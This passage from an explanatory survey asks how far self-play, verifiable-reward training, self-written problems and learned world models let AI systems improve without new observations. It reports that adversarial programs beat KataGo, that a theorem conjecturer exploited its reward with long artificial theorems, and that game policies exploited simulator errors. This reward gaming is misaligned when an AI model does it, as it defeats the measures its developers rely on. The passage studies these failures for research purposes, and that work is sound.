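Chess players made no comparable jump. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players from 1985 to 2021 and found that the best players improved gradually, with no clear extra gain from programs like AlphaZero. They suggest this is because older chess programs had already been stronger than any human for years, and the new ones added less than 30 Elo points. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo had been far weaker than the top professionals, so players had much more to learn at once. Faster games and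 the pandemic may also have lowered the quality of chess in the last years of the data.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero had worked out chess ideas unfamiliar to the best human players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas inside its network. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished move sequences AlphaZero's search had chosen from those it had rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

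In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square from which a Black pawn can drive it away. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's bishop ends up. That looks more efficient, but it leaves Black's pawn on its starting square, so the queen sacrifice no longer works.

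Four leading grandmasters tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One grandmaster went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while another barely improved, from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. As a group, they improved on eight of the 13 ideas and got worse on two.

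The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may just have started looking for stranger moves. A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues note in an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), that people often choose moves that a human opponent will find hard to answer, while AlphaZero assumes that its opponent will play as well as it does. Some of the grandmasters' "wrong" answers might therefore be sensible choices in a tournament.

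The evidence from Go and chess suggests that expert analysis of a fixed set of rules can remain incomplete for centuries, even when thousands of capable people work on it. Players learned the missing ideas from programs' moves rather than by thinking longer. Those moves were observations for the players, although the programs had worked them out from rules the players already knew.

### Positions and partners that self-play misses

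A program can be far stronger than any human on average and still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. The programs won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, though they did not play Go well in general. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

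The likely cause is that two copies of KataGo playing each other rarely reach such positions, so KataGo gets little practice at them. Elo ratings can hide this kind of weakness, because they assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. That assumption can fail, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

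The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, even though adding the missing positions to the training is the obvious defence. Computing alone could in principle still remove it, but there are too many positions to practise them all, and a new opponent can search for those the training missed.

In games with more than two players, self-play has a problem that more computing can't solve. In a balanced game between two players with exactly opposed interests, a fully converged self-play strategy will not lose on average against anyone. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains why this guarantee does not carry over to games that involve cooperation. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and usually need each other's support to advance. The "no-press" version forbids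 talking, so players must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

Different conventions can work equally well if everyone follows them, such as driving on the left or on the right. No one can work out which side a country drives on from the mechanics of cars. Similarly, programs that learn Diplomacy only from each other may settle on conventions that human players don't share. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), further self-play tended to move a program away from strategies that worked with people. Stopping the training early made the program more effective against models of human players, as did continuing to draw its candidate moves from a model of human games.

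The later Diplomacy program Diplodocus combined self-play with a model of human play that kept its strategy close to what people do. It performed well with human players, including experts, in a 200-game tournament. Its developers needed records of human games for this, because the rules of Diplomacy do not determine which conventions people will follow.

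## Can a language model improve by solving problems and checking the answers?

AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determined the result of every game. Language models can learn in a similar way from many problems in mathematics and programming, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Someone who doesn't know how to factor 2,021 can still confirm that it equals 43 × 47 with a single multiplication. A model can attempt a problem many times, check the attempts and train on those that pass, so that it learns from better answers than it usually gives.

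### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

The standard form of this loop is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It usually starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For mathematics, the verifier often compares the final answer with an answer key, and for programming it runs the code against unit tests. Training then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

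In GRPO, a widely used version, the size of the change depends on how an attempt did compared with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

$r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

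An answer key written by people gives the model outside information, and so do unit tests that record what somebody wants a program to do. A proof checker needs only the rules of logic and a statement to prove, so the loop of solving and checking can run in mathematics without any observations.

Some systems have the model check its own answers. The benefit depends on the generation–verification gap, which is how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the model's answers overall. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers right, and its check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. About 43% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 23 percentage points. If training raises the model's accuracy to 90% and the check stays the same, about 96% of accepted answers are right and the gap is only 6 points. If the check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, there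 is no gap, and training on its results won't help.

Researchers call this kind of self-improvement sharpening. The model could already produce the good answers, and training makes them more likely. Like AlphaGo Zero's self-play, this adds no Shannon information but makes existing information more usable. An answer that once took hundreds of attempts and a check may now come on the first attempt.

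### Does the training add abilities?

Researchers try to separate sharpening from new ability with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the chance is zero, no number of attempts will earn a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce.

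Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems in a single attempt. After training, it has a 50% chance on 40 of them and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 20%, while its pass@256 falls from 92% to 40%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and ran similar tests on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In one training run,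 the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same result. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school-level word problems, and for five of the six clear cases on the AIME. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

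Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable at solutions they could already produce, without adding new ways of reasoning. The base model also solved nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version solved, and it assigned high probability to the trained version's solutions. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the student's score no matter how many attempts were allowed, which makes sense because the teacher's solutions brought in information from outside.

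*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argued in reply that making a model more reliable at single steps can give it an ability it lacked. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes all five only 0.24% of the time. Training that raises each step to 70% raises the whole to about 17%. The paper tested this with four invented systems of algebra. In one of them, the letters *a* to *g* stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base seven, and a model has to combine moves along a line. Moving forward by "ad" (3) and then back by "ef" (33) is the same as moving back by "ec" (30).

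Wang and colleagues trained the models only on single operations, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations each. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models, from Meta and Google, worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models, from Alibaba, declined little.

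A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. A model with the 0.24% chance from the example would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time. So the experiment does not refute the claim that the base model could already produce the solutions, but it does show that training on easy problems can make a hard one solvable in practice.

### Two further tests

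Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get models past problems on which every attempt fails. They first measured how many attempts, up to 256, a model needed to solve each training problem. They then picked ten hard problems that it could solve and ten that it could not, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them. Next, they trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole procedure three times with each of five models.

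Across three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had left 538 test problems unsolved, and the retrained models solved 226 of these. The retrained models still left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

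This experiment suggests that a few dozen examples are enough to get a model producing some correct solutions that reinforcement learning can reward. Because the teacher's solutions are outside information, it doesn't show that a model can extend its range unaided. Ordinary training had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, pass@256 on the MATH500 test fell from 73.6% to 55.4%, while for Qwen3-8B it rose from 91.7% to 96.4%, a larger gain than with the teacher's help.

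Some of the gains may come from models learning to finish and format their answers. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B initially solved only 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones within 256 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 68% for the base version of the same model on four years of the exam. A gap that large suggests that the conditions of Cai and colleagues' test hid much of what the model could do.

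Zhang and colleagues asked which parts of a trained model's behaviour account for its better scores. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 120 AIME problems, on which reinforcement learning had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write each solution but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training.

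One of those tokens was "Alright", which the trained model almost always opened with. Forcing the base model to start with that word was enough to raise its score to 13.2%. Later token choices raised the score further, but simple rules could not reproduce them. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking a step, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its score to 4.5%, so the benefit apparently came from pausing at the right moment.

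Sharpening in a strict mathematical sense did not explain the gain either. The researchers sampled solutions in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model, which favours solutions that were already probable. For example, three answers with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% would then have probabilities of about 61%, 19% and 19%. This helps only when the most probable answer is right. It added two to four points on the easier MATH500 problems, but on the AIME it was no better than taking the most probable token at every step.

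A larger set of attempts gave these results:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

In the first two rows, the trained model's advantage is gone by 256 attempts, which matches the finding of Yue and colleagues. The last row suggests that reliability can improve without a loss of range. The combined method solved more problems than the trained model, with a 95% range of 0.8 to 11.0 points for the difference. Its lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95% range for that difference just includes zero. The combined method also runs both models at every step, so equal numbers of attempts do not use equal amounts of computing.

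The experiments are more consistent than the dispute about "new abilities" suggests. Ordinary training of this kind mostly makes existing skills more reliable and often makes a model's solutions less varied. But hard problems take many steps, so a more reliable model can solve some that previously would have required an impractical amount of computation. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 40 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

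### Models that write their own problems

A model that has learned everything it can from a fixed set of problems needs new ones to keep improving, and in several systems it writes them itself. The developers often call this learning from "zero data", meaning that they supply no collection of training problems. These systems still start from language models trained on a great deal of human text. The models in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* instead started from random parameters.

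In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves programming tasks. Each task is to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A computer runs each proposed program to check that it works, is safe and gives the same result every time. Running it also supplies the right answer, so the model's solutions can be checked exactly without an answer key.

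R-Zero, another 2025 system, has no such check. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions and a second copy answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the question writer's reward is

$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. If five of ten answers agree, the reward before the penalty is 1, and if nine agree it is 0.2. This steers the writer towards questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless. It also steers it towards questions on which the majority answer is least trustworthy, since half of the attempts disagree with it.

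*When Updating Stops Being Learning*, by another group (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared Absolute Zero and R-Zero on the same models and seven mathematics tests. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.6% before training, 46.5% after Absolute Zero and 48.9% after R-Zero. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 49.3%, 52.7% and 54.7%. R-Zero did better despite its weaker check on answers, perhaps because it practised mathematics while Absolute Zero practised programming.

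*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tool use, in which a model calls outside software such as a booking system. A generator writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call. Simple programs then check that the tool is on the list, that the call has all the required parts and that its values appear in the request. The generator is rewarded most for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time. It gets no difficulty reward if the solver never matches its answer, because such a task is probably faulty.

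Acikgoz and colleagues report that training nearly doubled the starting model's low score, a relative improvement of 92.5%, and that the trained model did better than models trained on human-made examples under the same conditions. The solver's reward depends on matching the generator's own answer. This is good practice for choosing a tool and filling in its fields, but it can't teach the model how a real booking system behaves when a flight is full.

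Questions about the world are harder to practise this way. According to *Dr. Zero* (2026), methods that write their own problems often do poorly on open-ended factual questions because they lack varied data and tools. *Dr. Zero* therefore lets the model, which still writes its own questions, use a search engine, and the search results are observations.

Some methods called self-play are closer to imitation. In SPIN, for example, the model learns to prefer an expert's written answers to its own earlier ones. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to matching the expert's answers as closely as possible. The method therefore needs those answers and doesn't reward the model for surpassing them.

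### Why the gains level off or reverse

A Go program kept improving through self-play for 40 days, but language models that write their own problems usually peak early. The study that compared Absolute Zero and R-Zero ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the last. Performance rose, levelled off and then declined with all six self-training methods, and the same happened with a Llama model and on programming tasks.

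The researchers also found an early warning that accuracy was about to peak. After each round, they trained a small model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how well it predicted the next round's. When the new material was no harder to predict than the old, it added little information. This happened one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping at that point raised the six methods' average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%.

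Weak self-checking is one likely cause of the decline. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, describe a 7-billion-parameter model that trained on its own answers to mathematics problems. Its score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that errors in its answers had accumulated, though they did not test this by correcting the answers.

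Many systems use AI judges where no exact check exists. In one test, nine models judged 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or tone might mislead them. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked the better answer 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 36%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With written criteria to follow, both reached 75%, which still leaves one verdict in four wrong. A model that trains on such verdicts can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones.

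Training can also collapse when the verifier makes no mistakes of this kind, so better checking would not solve the whole problem. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using a program to grade the results. The model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but scores in shorter runs with several random seeds also rose and then fell. GRPO gave better final results than the simpler algorithm Lin used first, but scores still dropped about 17 points from their peak within each stage of training.

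Lin attributes the collapse to a loss of variety, as the model settles on a few patterns that happened to earn rewards. Between the fourth and fifteenth rounds of the R-Zero experiment, the average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4, and pass@8 fell from 75% to 56%, a pattern that resembles model collapse. These measurements alone can't show whether lost variety causes the decline or merely accompanies it. An experiment with theorem proving provides stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the training method and observed the effect.

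### Practice with a proof checker

Mathematics is the strongest case for learning without new observations. In a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof, so a model gets no reward for a flawed one, however convincing it sounds. The computer can also check proofs of new theorems that the model invents, even when there is no known answer to compare them with.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used Lean to train a model on 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate level. The model plays three parts. A solver tries to prove the theorems. For each one it has not yet proved, a conjecturer writes an easier, related theorem for practice. A guide, which is a copy of the original model, scores how relevant and how clearly stated the practice theorem is. The conjecturer's reward is

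$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

$R_{\text{guide}}$ is the guide's score. $R_{\text{solve}}$ is one minus the solver's success rate, so it is 7/8 for a practice theorem that the solver proves in one of eight attempts. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30%.

Without the guide, the conjecturer learned to exploit this reward. It wrote long, artificial theorems that were difficult enough to score well but helped the solver little. Eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "this or that or that", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. Their conclusions were also almost ten times as long. The solver had more practice material than before but made less progress on the real theorems. The proof checker could not prevent this because the proofs were all valid.

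Removing the guide did modest harm over the whole run. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Basing each practice theorem on an unproved one mattered more. When the conjecturer had neither an unproved theorem to work from nor the guide, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

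The experiment also tested how variety in the solver's proofs affects learning. Under one common training rule, the solver's attempts at a given theorem quickly became nearly identical, so it proved the theorem either every time or never. The conjecturer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than the solver would have alone. Under a rule that preserved variety, the solver and conjecturer both kept improving. This is good evidence that losing variety can stop progress in self-play, at least in this setting.

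After 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts each. The smaller model had produced about 1,900 outputs per theorem, so the comparison shows what long practice can achieve but is weak evidence about which model is better. A more informative result is that the self-play system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. A second run of the ordinary method might also have proved some of these, but the practice theorems probably helped, because the solver trained on more of them as it came closer to proving each target.

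This gets around the problem of zero reward without needing a teacher's solutions. For one theorem about a triangle, the conjecturer wrote a version that assumed an order for the lengths of the sides, which is a useful first case in proving the original. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, studied when such steps can continue. They describe mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbours. They prove that if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves at random between neighbours is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. The result depends on assumptions about what the prover can do, so it shows that endless progress is possible in principle, but current systems may not achieve it.

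Formal mathematics still depends on people for work that the checker does not cover. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 theorems that software had translated from ordinary mathematical writing. They discarded about a third because an AI model judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. People also wrote the guide's instructions, after checking many of the conjecturer's theorems for flaws.

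## Can a learned simulator stand in for the world?

Chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can practise them in a perfect simulator. A robot in a kitchen has no such rules for predicting what will happen when it pulls on a drawer. It can try the drawer, which is slow and might break something, or it can learn to predict the result from records of past attempts and practise on the predictions. A learned simulator of this kind is called a world model.

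Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, combined the two approaches in a method called Dyna. The learner acts in the world and records each situation, what it did and what followed. It trains a world model on these records and practises inside the model to improve its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. It then uses the improved policy to collect new records in the world, and the cycle repeats.

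Sutton tested Dyna on a navigation task. To see how it saves real steps, suppose a reward lies ten steps down a corridor and the learner initially values every square at zero. After each step, it updates its estimate of the value of the square it just left, using its estimate for the square it reached. On the first trip, it learns only that the last square before the reward is valuable. Each later trip extends this by one square, so the learner needs ten trips to find out that the starting square is valuable. With a world model, it can make the last nine trips in simulation. The brain may do something similar when it replays recent experience during rest.

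By the data processing inequality, this practice adds no information about the corridor beyond what the records contain. But an imperfect world model can still be useful. Sutton (1991), in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting*, expected planning to work with "ofttimes incorrect world models". How much error a learner can tolerate depends largely on how long the simulated runs are.

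### How errors build up

A simulator predicts each step from its own prediction of the previous one, so one mistake can make every later step wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, a 50-step run has a $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, chance of containing no mistakes. A 200-step run has a 13% chance, and raising that to 61% would require each step to be right 99.75% of the time. A run four times as long therefore needs about a quarter of the error rate per step to have the same chance of containing no mistakes.

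The usual defence is to keep simulated runs short, often 15 to 20 steps. In this example, runs of that length have a better than 80% chance of containing no mistakes. The learner can still learn a long task from short runs if they start from many different recorded situations. At the end of each run, it adds an estimate of the reward still to come, so it doesn't have to simulate the rest.

Many mistakes are harmless, however. A simulated cup that is two millimetres out of place probably makes no difference to a robot that wants to pick it up. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a limit on how far a policy's total reward in a simulator can differ from its total reward in the world. In slightly simplified notation, it is

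$$\text{difference} \le \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma h}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma g)}\,\varepsilon_d$$

$\varepsilon_r$ is the simulator's largest error in predicting the reward for one step, and $\varepsilon_d$ is its largest error in predicting the next situation. The discount $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $g$ limits how much an existing error can grow in one step, and $h$ limits how much that error can change the reward.

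Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $h$ is 1. If existing errors halve at every step, the limit multiplies $\varepsilon_d$ by about 16. If they stay the same size, it multiplies $\varepsilon_d$ by 90. If they grow by more than about 11% a step, the formula gives no limit. So a simulator can be useful for a stable task, such as sliding a box along a wall, but useless for one in which tiny differences grow quickly, even if it is equally accurate at each step of both tasks.

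The limit held in all 525 cases that Timor and colleagues tested, but it was typically about 65 times the actual difference, so it is more useful for understanding what makes errors matter than for predicting their size. Timor and colleagues also show that random errors in the rewards average out over many simulated runs, while systematic errors don't.

### Policies that exploit the simulator's mistakes

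Training makes a simulator's systematic errors more dangerous because it favours policies that score well in the simulator, including those that score well because of the errors. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that researchers often call this model exploitation.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, ran a full Dyna loop on a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes of towers. The policy trained only in simulated runs of 1,400 steps, far longer than usual. If the simulator were 99% accurate at each step, fewer than one such run in a million would be free of mistakes. Kieto used the real game to collect new records for the world model and to choose between versions of the policy by testing them.

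The final policy won 70.2% of 600 real games against the opponent supplied with the game. It won only from the stronger of the two sides, from which the supplied opponent always wins when it plays itself. Neither the policy nor the supplied opponent ever won from the weaker side. But an untrained policy won no games even from the stronger side, so the policy had learned a great deal from practice in the simulator.

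Before Kieto added safeguards, the policy's win rate repeatedly rose to about half and then fell almost to zero within four to six updates. No measurement inside the simulator tracked the fall. The simulator gave too much reward for gaining experience safely, and training also penalised deaths, so the policy learned to stop fighting. In real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins. Kieto stopped the collapses by removing the penalty for deaths and keeping each new policy close to the one that had done best in real games.

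The world model had been fairly accurate about towers in the games it was trained on, but in the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as there were. After 200 steps, its predictions of the heroes' health were worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Training it on the policy's newest games reduced the ratio for towers to 1.16. Kieto then trained policies from the same starting point in the old and new world models. Those trained in the new one won 58.2% of real games, compared with 49.0% for those trained in the old one.

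In robotics, too, a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed robot policy gets into, and the old records contain few of those. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that keeps adding the policy's latest runs to the simulator's training data.

Even the retrained game simulator left out important parts of the game. It produced only 17% as many stuns as the real game, and its heroes died less than half as often. In real games, the policy stunned an enemy before only 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the supplied opponent. It also lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto infers that a policy learns only the parts of a game that its simulator represents well. That is plausible but untested, and an earlier version of the policy already played in much the same style. A direct test would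 be to improve the simulated stuns and see whether the policy stuns enemies more often.

The project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, so Kieto does not claim that the simulator reduced the amount of real data needed.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

Sometimes a learner can't collect new data. A hospital can't let a half-trained program try treatments on patients, but it may have years of records of what doctors did and how the patients fared. Learning a policy from such records alone is called offline reinforcement learning.

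Such a learner can do better than anyone in the records by joining good parts of different ones. Suppose one traveller went from home to the station and then to a park. Another went from an office to the same station and took a train to the airport. Nobody travelled from home to the airport, but the records contain both halves of the journey. A common method finds the connection by estimating the value $Q$ of each action in each situation:

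$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ is the next situation. The last term is the value of the best action available in $s'$. If taking the train to the airport is worth 10 points and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then going from home to the station is worth 9 points, even though the traveller who made that trip went on to the park.

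The same formula causes trouble with actions nobody tried. Suppose a bus also leaves from the station, no traveller in the records took it, and the learner wrongly guesses it is worth 12 points. The formula takes the highest value, so the learner chooses the bus and also raises its estimate for every route to the station. One ride would correct the mistake, but the learner can't travel and has only the records to learn from.

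Having many untried actions makes this worse, because a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick the one it overrates most. Suppose ten actions are all worth the same, and the learner's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

Offline methods therefore penalise choices that the data do not cover. One approach lowers the estimated reward where the world model is uncertain, for example where several models trained on the same records disagree. If the penalty for the bus is 5 points, its value falls from 12 to 7, and the learner takes the train. Another approach penalises the policy for departing from what people in the records did. With either approach, the bus may be the better choice, but the learner will never find out. The data's coverage limits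 offline learning however much computing is available.

### Diamonds from recorded play

The best-known test of offline practice in a world model uses Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a randomly generated world, dig up materials and make tools. To get a diamond, a player must collect wood, make better and better pickaxes, and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

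An earlier program, Dreamer 3, learned to find diamonds by playing the game itself, without using human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. However, Dreamer 3 played with a simplified way of making tools.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program trained without live play. Its data were 2,541 hours of video of paid players, with their mouse movements and key presses. The program first learned to predict the next video frames from the previous ones and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task such as mining iron. Finally, it practised inside its own world model, starting from recorded scenes.

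During this practice, Dreamer 4 had to pay a penalty for departing from the imitation policy:

$$0.3 \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

$\pi(a)$ and $\pi_0(a)$ are the probabilities that the new policy and the imitation policy, respectively, give to action $a$. If the new policy always takes an action that the imitation policy takes half the time, the sum is 0.7. If the imitation policy takes it 1% of the time, the sum is 4.6. The penalty therefore lets the learner do more often what people sometimes did, but strongly discourages it from doing what they almost never did.

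Hafner and colleagues then tested the program in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. The table compares it with two programs that only imitated the players. One started from random parameters and the other from Dreamer 4's world model.

| Item obtained | Imitation from random parameters | Imitation from the world model | Dreamer 4, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
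| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The diamond result comes from only seven successful games, so the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The iron pickaxe result is better evidence that practice helped. Without new observations, practice raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time in successful games from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

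Learning to predict video also helped, even before any simulated practice. It accounts for most of the rise in the iron pickaxe success rate from 0.6% to 16.9%, although the program that started from random parameters also trained on fewer of the recordings. By predicting what happens next, the model apparently learned things about the game that helped it choose actions.

People also supplied some of the knowledge. During the test, the program followed a fixed list of subtasks, such as mining three blocks of iron ore and then building a furnace, so it did not have to discover the order itself.

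A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks in the simulator, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft simulator tested. But its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

Hafner and colleagues also tested what the recordings had to cover. Minecraft has an underworld, the Nether, that looks quite different from its surface. A model trained only on surface recordings predicted Nether scenes poorly. Another model trained on video of both places, but with key presses only for the surface. For Nether scenes, this gave about three quarters of the improvement in prediction that came from having all the key presses. So the effects of pressing a key carried over to the new place, but the model needed video of that place first.

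Later work improved on Dreamer 4's result by drawing on much more video. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, a system in which one model generates a video of what a good player would do next and another works out which actions would produce it. The first model had already trained on internet-scale video. When the only other training data for either model was recordings of Minecraft play, Mirror found diamonds in 5.5% of games, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate.

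That figure comes from seven successes in 128 games, so it is also uncertain, though the advantage over Dreamer 4 is probably real. The cause of the advantage is less clear, because Mirror's video model had 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for all of Dreamer 4, and Mirror used different rules for moving between subtasks. Mirror also didn't practise inside a world model, so its success is weak evidence of how much such practice can add. The result does suggest that video from outside the game can supply much of what the recordings lack.

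Ryu and colleagues also trained a version without showing it which keys the recorded players pressed. It learned what the keys do by playing for about 140 hours, and then made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of games but found no diamonds. Its clumsy play often led it into situations human players rarely encounter, where its video model gave poor guidance.

These rates are low by current standards for Minecraft. In one setting of *EviCraft* (2026), agents built on large language models found diamonds in 32% to 40% of games. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that finished the game. Such agents start with far more outside information than Dreamer 4 had, so their results don't show how much a learner can get from 2,541 hours of play.

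### How many observations can computing replace?

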